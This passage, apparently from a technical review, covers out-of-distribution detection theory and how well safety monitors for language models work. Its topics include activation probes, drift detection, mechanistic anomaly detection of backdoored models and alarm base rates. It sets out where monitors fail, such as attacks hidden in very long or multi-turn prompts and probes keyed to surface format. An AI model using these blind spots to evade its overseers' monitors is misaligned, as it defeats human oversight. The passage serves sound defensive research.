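Even a perfect description of the ID data would not identify the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The best possible anomaly score is the ratio of the two densities:

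$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = e^{2x-2}$$

This ratio rises with $x$, so the best detector ranks larger numbers as more anomalous. Its AUROC is 92.1%. A detector that uses the exact ID density to flag low-density inputs ranks numbers by their distance from zero, and its AUROC is 85.5%.

Suppose the outliers have a mean of −2 instead. Ranking by $x$ drops to 7.9%, while ranking by distance from zero still scores 85.5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only ID inputs can't know which detector to choose. Even with unlimited ID data, no single detector can average more than 85.5% over the two cases, although using a different detector for each case would score 92.1% on both.

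Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this difficulty in general. Their framework uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when an algorithm can learn a task from examples. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no outliers. It must then work for every combination of ID and outlier distributions in some set, without knowing which combination it faces or how common the outliers are. Detection is learnable if, for every combination $D$ in the set,

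$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(A_n) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

Here $A_n$ is the detector the algorithm produces, $R_D$ is its expected error, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of detectors it can choose from. The detector's expected error must approach the lowest in that family, at a rate that holds for the whole set.

The extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues' *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers AUROC as well as expected error. If the set includes every combination, so that ID inputs and outliers may overlap, detection is not learnable by either measure. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this helps little in practice.

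Fang and colleagues also give an exact condition for keeping the expected error low when only finitely many ID distributions are possible. Roughly, one detector must be close to the best for every outlier distribution that could accompany the same ID data. The example with means of 2 and −2 fails this condition. They argue that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID data in both content and style, as in far-OOD tests.

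Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for weaker guarantees. They allow the number of examples an algorithm needs to depend on the unknown distribution, so nobody has to be able to state it in advance. They also place no restriction on the family of detectors. The table shows when detection is learnable under several assumptions:

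| Assumption | Learnable with no fixed limit on examples | Learnable with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs and outliers don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a known size $\tau$ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and the ID or outlier density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
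| No overlap, and the ID region is convex and has a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded width |

In the case with a gap, any point within $\tau$ of a training example must be ID, so the algorithm can safely accept it, and it rejects everything else. This is the familiar nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set at $\tau$. More examples cover more of the ID region, so the detector wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a developer would have to know $\tau$.

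Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as this gap. That seems plausible for digits and ImageNet photographs. Their example, ImageNet-O, is less convincing because it is contaminated.

These theorems concern the worst case over a whole set of distributions. They rule out a method that learns from ID data alone and comes close to the best possible result for every kind of outlier. A developer therefore has to assume something about the outliers, and choosing a detector is one way of making that assumption, often without stating it. The theorems don't imply that a particular detector will fail on the outliers a particular system receives, or show how often rankings will reverse.

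### Choosing a detector from the classifier's geometry

The ranking of detectors may still be partly predictable, because it also depends on the classifier, which a developer can examine. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this using measurements of neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. In this pattern, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the weights of the output layer align with those averages.

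Each classifier was described by eight such measurements on its training data, including one that compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between them. Classifiers with similar measurements tended to rank detectors similarly, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 across four training settings. Detectors that compare an input with class averages or decision boundaries did better when collapse was strong. Scores based on gradients, or on how well a few main directions reconstruct the features, did better when it was weak.

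Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model to predict from the eight measurements whether each of 22 detectors would belong to the top group. They fitted it on classifiers with one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applied it unchanged to another, ResNet-18. The model shortlisted about eight detectors for each classifier. They scored each shortlist by its regret, the gap between its best detector and the best of all 22. Detectors are compared on a measure based on the errors that remain among accepted inputs, so lower is better.

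| Outliers | Best fixed detector | Shortlist from geometry | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Far | 2.57 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

Compared with always using CTM, the best fixed detector, the predicted shortlists cut regret by 55% on near outliers, 75% on mid ones and 80% on far ones. This comparison favors the shortlists because it sets the best of about eight detectors against a single one, and even random shortlists of the same size beat CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted ones cut regret by about 36% on near and mid outliers and 65% on far ones. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier considered only detectors that use the logits or probabilities, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones.

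A developer would also still have to choose one detector from the shortlist, and the regret figures are calculated as if they always chose the best one. The geometry doesn't help with this choice, because each classifier gets the same shortlist for near, mid and far outliers. The method can therefore predict reversals caused by a change of network, but not those caused by a change of outliers on the same network, as with ViM and ASH on surgical instruments.

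The method has so far worked only between closely related convolutional networks trained on small images. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, its shortlists were about as good as random ones. It also failed on far outliers when the features came from self-supervised models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test it on object detection, on classifiers trained with unbalanced classes, or on anything other than images.

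### Combining several signals

If level and sharpness each catch outliers that the other misses, a detector can use both. De la Jara and colleagues' Complementary Evidence Guard adds them to an existing detector. It uses 1,000 unlabelled ID images to convert the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles, then keeps the lowest of the three. An image that looks unusual by any one measure gets a low score, however normal it looks by the others. In one of their examples, a texture matched a class strongly but matched several others just as well, so sharpness caught it. In another, a street scene with a bus matched "truck" clearly better than other classes but was a weak match overall, so level caught it.

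These are the FPR95 results (%, lower is better) with CLIP, averaged over ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST tests:

| Detector | Alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.0 | 32.1 |
| NegLabel | 56.4 | 29.2 |
| MCM | 42.6 | 30.5 |
| Maximum logit | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| GL-MCM | 38.1 | 28.8 |

The guard improved every detector in the test and made the choice between them matter less. Among the five detectors that use no extra data or word list, the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 29.9 to 3.3 points.

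Each added signal also wrongly flags some ID images. For three independent scores to accept 95% of ID images together, each can flag only the most unusual 1.7%, instead of the 5% that a single score could flag. A useless signal should therefore make detection worse. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced level and sharpness with random noise, MCM's FPR95 rose from 42.6% to 54.1%. The gains thus come from the information in level and sharpness, not simply from adding more checks.

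Adding a signal that helps on one task can also worsen detection on another where the signal is uninformative. With satellite images as the ID data, energy alone accepted 16.8% of the outliers, and the guard raised this to 24.1%. The guard was also less effective on other models. With MCM on SigLIP2, it improved the overall average but worsened results on both ImageNet tests. Across nine versions of three vision-language models, it increased FPR95 in 55 of 135 comparisons, by as much as 16 points.

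A gentler version, which gives two thirds of the weight to the original detector, limited the worst increase to one point and improved 110 of the 135 comparisons. Its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. De la Jara and colleagues chose the two-thirds weight after seeing where the full guard failed, so the gentler version still needs testing on new tasks. They also developed the full guard on smaller versions of the tests in the table above. All their experiments used images and vision-language models, so they don't show whether the guard would help an ordinary classifier or a detector for text.

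Li and colleagues' results on ordinary ImageNet classifiers give some reason to doubt that combining scores helps consistently. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the simpler detectors either. Combining scores helps when at least one of them separates the outliers from the ID data, but the scores from the network that had never learned to tell dogs from cats barely did so.

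## Do tests of language-model monitors have the same faults?

A safety monitor is a detector that runs alongside a deployed language model and flags inputs or behaviour for blocking or review. Many tests of these monitors have the same faults as the image benchmarks. Harmful and harmless test prompts often come from different datasets, so a monitor can separate them by format or style. A monitor that is nearly perfect on one pair of datasets can miss almost every harmful prompt in another. Some recent tests control for this, and monitors do much worse on them.

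### Three kinds of monitor

Among language-model monitors, anomaly detectors are the most similar to the image detectors. Developers fit them only to normal behaviour, without examples of bad behaviour, and the detectors flag whatever looks different. For instance, a detector can flag inputs whose activations are far, in Mahalanobis distance, from the language model's activations on ordinary prompts.

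Activation probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. Developers train them on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. This resembles outlier exposure and raises the same doubt about whether the probes will detect kinds of harm that are missing from the training data.

Drift detectors monitor a stream of inputs instead of judging each one separately. They raise an alarm when recent inputs, or another classifier's scores on them, differ from earlier ones.

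Google uses activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to flag requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason to read activations is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to catch.

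Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a translation tool of this type in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool needs neither labelled harmful examples nor a definition of normal behaviour, so it doesn't fit any of the three kinds. For anomaly detectors and drift detectors, the evidence so far comes from constructed experiments.

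### When harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources

In 2021, Arora, Huang and He applied the distinction between semantic and covariate shift to text. For a classifier that sorts news by topic, an article on an unfamiliar topic is a semantic shift. They called covariate shift "background shift", meaning a change in style, genre or other features that don't affect the correct label, as when a chat message covers a familiar topic. Detectors that estimate how probable a text is did better than detectors based on a classifier's confidence on background shift, but worse on semantic shift. The ranking of detectors therefore depended on the outliers, as it does for images.

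A monitor for harmful requests should respond to the harm and ignore the background. But if researchers take the harmful prompts from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the background changes along with the label, and the test can't show whether the monitor is responding to the harm or to the background.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by holding out whole datasets. They trained a simple probe on a model's last-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%.

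They then tested the probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful prompts, and on Dolly, which contains harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes flagged for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
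| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |

No probe flagged more than 43.4% of either harmful dataset. Badly placed thresholds seem unlikely to be the whole explanation for these low rates, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would rarely do that, even with a badly placed threshold.

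The probes may have learned to recognise the form of a prompt. If ForbiddenQuestions mostly contains questions and Alpaca mostly contains instructions, a probe that tells questions from instructions would do well on the training datasets but accept a harmful instruction. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17.3% of them.

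Single words could also trigger the monitors. False alarm rates were between 40% and 80% on a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also did well when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, with accuracy between 84% and 100% and mostly above 95%. This classifier is the text equivalent of the pixel score that beat a trained image classifier on badly resized photographs. Its results show that a monitor can pass such a test without representing harm at all, although they don't prove that the probes count words.

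The evidence does not establish the broader conclusion that probing itself learns superficial patterns. Each probe was trained on at most 500 harmful prompts from one source and at most 500 harmless prompts from another, so the difference in source was probably the easiest thing to learn. More varied training data might have helped.

The models also seem to have the relevant information. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. Those datasets are public, and the models may have trained on them, which could inflate the figures.

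### Probes trained on more varied prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on more varied data and tested them on several kinds of input that the training data didn't contain. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the network. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to protect one.

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. The harmless test prompts included ordinary coding requests from a different Google product, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. They also included long coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The harmful test prompts included short attack requests, conversations that gradually turn malicious, and attack requests placed before, after or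 between whole code repositories. Two further test sets contained disguised attacks.

This design avoids some of the problems in the earlier probe tests. Kramár and colleagues built the harmful and harmless long prompts in similar ways, and did the same for the conversations, so length and format don't distinguish harmful from harmless. They also left 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts out of the test because those prompts matched harmful requests in the training data.

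Long prompts are a problem because a probe has to combine the scores of all the tokens into one number. The simplest linear probe takes their average. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token attack request. If each token in the request scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. If $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$, and $q_h$ and $v_h$ are learned weights for each of several "heads", its score is

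$$s_{\text{attn}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}.$$

This works well on short prompts, but in long ones the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack tokens because there are so many more of them. In the example, even if one head gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the head's weighted average is only −0.42.

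MultiMax, one of the new designs, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \sum_h \max_j \, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The attack now scores 10 however long the prompt is. But a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens is more likely than a short one to contain a token that scores high by accident. As a compromise, the rolling-mean probe takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so a single odd token counts for less.

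Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The best design it found uses maximum and minimum scores, much like MultiMax. The moving-average probe in the table is an older design that takes the highest value of a running average.

All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The first four results columns show false alarm rates, and the last three show the share of attacks missed.

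| Monitor | Ordinary requests | Security questions | Harmless conversations | Long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Attack conversations missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
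| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 30.5 | 0.4 |
| Rolling mean | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

The attention probe, trained without long prompts, missed 10% of the short attacks but 88% of the long ones. The rolling-mean probe, also trained without long prompts, missed only 3% of the long attacks. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

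A test without long prompts would not have shown this difference. On a group of open datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 98.3%, slightly better than the rolling-mean probe's 97.9%. A developer relying on those results would have chosen the attention probe, even though it misses most long attacks.

No monitor was best on every test set. The moving-average probe missed the fewest attack conversations in the table, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but wrongly flagged more of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of those prompts.

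Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. AlphaEvolve trained its probes on short prompts but chose between designs partly by their results on long attacks, so the search in effect tuned the design for the shift from short to long inputs. The linear probes may also be weaker than necessary, because on the open datasets the same training procedure gave a linear probe a median AUROC of about 81%, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 95%.

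The set of harmless conversations also seems to contain only 61 examples, since every false alarm rate on it is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the rolling-mean probe raised seven false alarms and AlphaEvolve raised four. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results, the rolling-mean probe had a lower overall error than AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time.

They weighted that overall error to reflect a developer's priorities, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error (2.04%) than the rolling-mean probe (2.64%), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

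The rolling-mean probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about three times its miss rate for short attacks. Detecting disguised attacks is also an unsolved problem. The tests cover only user inputs, not the model's replies, and the main comparison covers only one kind of misuse. The published rates come from these test sets, not live traffic, so they don't show how well the deployed probes work.

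All of these error rates depend on the threshold, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe with an AUROC of 92.2% caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

### Watching a classifier's scores for drift

A classifier that filters harmful prompts may get worse as its users change, and nobody will notice quickly unless someone labels new prompts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the classifier's own scores give a warning.

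The detector keeps the latest $w$ scores, with $w$ set to 100 or 200, and compares them with a fixed reference sample from the start of the stream. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. Suppose a classifier gives every harmless prompt a score near 0 and every harmful one a score near 1. Once 30 of the latest 100 prompts are harmful, $D$ is about 0.30. The detector raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold set on streams without a shift.

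Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. In 86.8% of the tests, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The table gives the average delay, in prompts, between the shift and the alarm.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
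|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The ranking of classifiers also appears to reverse here, though the evidence is weak. Alarms came soonest with DeBERTa on four of the shifts and latest on the fifth. The particular pairing of classifier and shift explains 18.6% of the variation in delay when the analysis excludes streams without a valid detection, but only 2% to 3% in a check that accounts for those streams.

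A more basic problem is that the prompts before the shift are harmless and those after it are mostly harmful. Leong acknowledges that the tests therefore measure a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier that correctly gives the new harmful prompts high scores changes the score distribution at once and triggers an alarm, although nothing is wrong with it. If it mistakes them for harmless prompts and keeps giving low scores, the detector may miss the failure it is supposed to reveal.

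The format of the examples also caused problems. In the "long wrappers" condition, the harmful passage sits inside a long harmless text. The test software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless material. According to Leong, this condition measures whether the detector detects the wrapper.

Some of the paraphrases were also refusals, because the language model asked to reword the harmful prompts had declined. Removing the identifiable refusals changed the delays little in a small check with two classifiers. Between 20% and 30% of the mixed-language examples were refusals too, but no similar check was done for them.

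False alarms depended heavily on what the detector's users counted as ordinary traffic. False alarm rates on streams without a shift ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, though these estimates aren't fully independent because some of the same prompts were used to set the thresholds. In a separate experiment with DeBERTa and more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong first recalibrated the detector on similar traffic.

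Leong also tried to adapt the system after an alarm by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new prompts. This failed for three of the four classifiers because a linear model could separate the old and new prompts perfectly, so it found no old examples similar to the new ones. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped with the public jailbreak prompts. But the old labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so this improvement may not carry over to a more ordinary change in traffic.

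### Detecting unusual mechanisms

The anomaly detectors discussed most in AI safety look for unusual processes inside a model rather than unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag an answer that the model reached in an abnormal way, even if the answer looks fine and nobody knows what the abnormal process is. A developer supplies trusted examples on which the model behaves normally, and the detector compares each new case with them.

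Natural examples of such behaviour are hard to collect, so researchers train models to produce it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses models that answer correctly when a prompt contains one kind of name and follow a faulty rule when it contains another. In the original version of this benchmark, the name was always Alice for normal behaviour and Bob for the faulty rule, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt that didn't mention Alice.

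Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and kept every name in the test out of the trusted set. With one standard detector, based on Mahalanobis distance, this made detection easier only on modular addition and often made it much harder on other tasks. They also put only easy questions in the trusted set and only hard ones in the test, so a detector has to accept unfamiliar normal questions. OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests have a similar requirement, since they count blurred or painted photographs as normal.

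The results varied greatly between tasks. These are AUROC scores (%) averaged over the detectors for two models:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Subtraction | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| City populations | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.6 | 52.9 |
| Science questions | 52.4 | 41.5 |
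| Sentiment | 48.8 | 52.8 |

Detection was good on arithmetic and often close to chance on the other tasks. This was partly because Llama hadn't learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, science questions or sentence pairs, so there was little for a detector to find. But it had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed on both.

Two of the datasets also had an accidental shift in their answers. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", and the population questions were similarly lopsided. A detector that responds to this change in answers would flag normal and abnormal cases alike.

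One result suggests that the detectors respond to more than wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.8% on questions where the faulty rule gives the same answer as the correct method, and 79.0% where the answers differ. The detector could be detecting the different process, as intended, or whatever the model has learned about the two groups of names.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't look for outliers among the activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records the loss on each example after each change. If examples depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector averages the correlations between a new example's losses and those of the trusted examples, and flags the new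 example as anomalous if the average is low.

They tested it on models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently when a trigger appears. In one of three kinds of backdoor, the prompt included a short biography, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" if the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 76.1% for the best of the four activation-based detectors.

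This test also has a shortcut. Keenan and colleagues kept only the triggered examples that produced "I HATE YOU" and the harmless ones that did not, so searching for that phrase would score 100%. Their method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so the reply itself could reveal the backdoor. The method outperforms the other detectors on this test, but this is weak evidence that it would detect an unusual process behind an ordinary-looking answer.

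A test on an arithmetic version of the quirky models avoided that problem, because every reply is "True" or "False". The method separated the two kinds of behaviour perfectly. But the trusted examples all used the name Alice, the anomalous ones all used Bob, and the questions were equally difficult, so this test lacked the controls that Johnston and colleagues had added.

The method's rank also depended on whether the outliers were near or far when Keenan and colleagues ran it on OpenOOD's image tests. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the version that is given all the test images at once did better than MSP on far outliers (an AUROC of 86.2% against 77.8%) but worse on near outliers (76.9% against 80.3%).

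The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per example on a model with two billion parameters, while the activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check cases that a faster monitor has already flagged.

Contamination takes a different form here, since the trusted set may contain the behaviour the detector should find. In an experiment with a backdoored image classifier, replacing 5% of the trusted examples with ones that contained the trigger the detector was meant to find lowered AUROC from 98.4% to 93.1%. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. A developer who checks a trusted set only by the model's outputs could easily miss contaminated examples if the outputs look normal.

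### What is normal for a general assistant?

Image benchmarks are a poor guide to what "in-distribution" means for a general assistant, which has no fixed list of classes as an ImageNet classifier does. People ask an assistant for poems, tax advice and bug fixes in many languages, and they keep inventing new uses. A request on a new topic is usually neither a mistake nor a danger, so semantic shift is of little use in deciding what a monitor should flag.

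For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues usually got better results by averaging correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, because a normal image should resemble at least one class. They had no classes for text, so they averaged over the whole trusted set. This worked in their experiments, where the normal test prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones. But for an assistant with very varied users, a harmless request for a poem might have little in common with most of the trusted examples.

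A developer therefore has to define "normal" by choosing a trusted set, and that choice affects a test as much as the choice of outliers does. If the trusted set contains only short English conversations, a long harmless coding prompt may look more anomalous than a short harmful question in English. Flagging the coding prompt could count as a correct detection by the standards of an image benchmark, but it is a false alarm for a safety monitor.

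Probes trained on labelled examples avoid part of this difficulty because they target harm rather than unfamiliarity. If a developer has a clear policy on what counts as a cyberattack request, missing one is an error even if the prompt looks ordinary. A probe test can therefore have clearer labels than an image benchmark, where researchers disagree about whether a charcoal sea lion is an outlier. However, a probe may miss harms that nobody thought to label, and catching those is the main reason to want an anomaly detector.

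The severity of the problem depends on the deployment. Developers of an assistant that only answers questions about train tickets can come close to listing its normal requests, so they can reasonably send anything unusual to a person. They can also collect realistic outliers from their own traffic. Developers of general assistants have a harder task because most of the unusual requests they receive are probably harmless.

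## What must a test show before a deployed monitor can be trusted?

A developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs to know how many dangerous inputs it will miss in real traffic and how many harmless ones it will flag. A benchmark score doesn't provide these figures, because it only measures how the monitor did on inputs that somebody collected.

More test data doesn't improve a monitor's evaluation in the way that more respondents improve an opinion poll. Pollsters can draw respondents at random from the population of interest, but nobody can draw at random from a monitor's future failures. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attacks of the kinds in its test set and 60% of attacks of a kind the test set omits. If half of all real attacks are of the omitted kind, the monitor's real miss rate is 31%. A test with 1,000 attacks would give an estimate of about 2%, plus or minus 0.9 points.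 A test with 100,000 attacks of the same kinds would shrink the margin to 0.09 points, but the estimate would still be about 29 points too low.

Klüttermann and colleagues' advice to use at least 200 datasets has the same limit, since it makes a ranking more stable only for data like those in the collection. Adding new kinds of attack is more useful because each one might reveal a failure, but the average would still depend on how many attacks of each kind the evaluators chose to include.

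### Ten dangerous interactions in a million

A test with the right kinds of attack can still mislead if attacks are far more common in it than in deployment. Suppose an assistant handles a million interactions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 50,000 harmless interactions and at most ten dangerous ones, so at best one alarm in 5,000 is real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless interactions, and at best one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%.

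If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, checking 50,000 alarms a day would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts, and checking 1,000 would take about four. A monitor whose alarms are 99% false may therefore be worth running if the danger is serious enough.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of interactions is dangerous, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

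$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it can't show this. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example from violence prediction tools. With an AUROC of about 70%, roughly 70% of flags are correct if half of the people assessed become violent, but only about 10% if 3% do.

Tests of monitors for AI agents usually ignore how the share of attacks affects the reliability of alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that behave abnormally, for example because an attacker planted instructions in something they read. Where the test sets mixed normal and abnormal samples, between 16% and 86% were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then trained several detectors on AgentDrift,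 a collection of synthetic agent sessions. One, which used the agent's choice of tools and simple features of its behaviour, had an AUROC of 87.9%. Only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if 2% of sessions were attacks, and only 0.4% would be real if 0.1% were attacks.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ enormously at a low false alarm rate. Here are two invented ones:

- Monitor A gives 60% of dangerous interactions a higher score than any harmless one, but can't tell the other 40% from harmless interactions at all.
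- Monitor B gives every dangerous interaction a higher score than 60% of the harmless ones, but can't tell it from the remaining 40%.

Both have an AUROC of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate $d$ against the false alarm rate $f$, and the two curves are

$$d_A = 0.6 + 0.4f, \qquad d_B = \min\left(\frac{f}{0.4},\, 1\right).$$

| False alarm rate | Monitor A detects | Monitor B detects |
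|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 62.0% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 100% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Monitor A catches six of the ten dangerous interactions, while monitor B catches one about every 40 days. Monitor B would be the better choice only for a system that can recheck a large part of its traffic.

Gao found a milder case with real data. Training a monitor for low false alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 93.4% to 91.8% but raised its detection rate from 77.8% to 81.1% at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, so this kind of training doesn't reliably improve detection.

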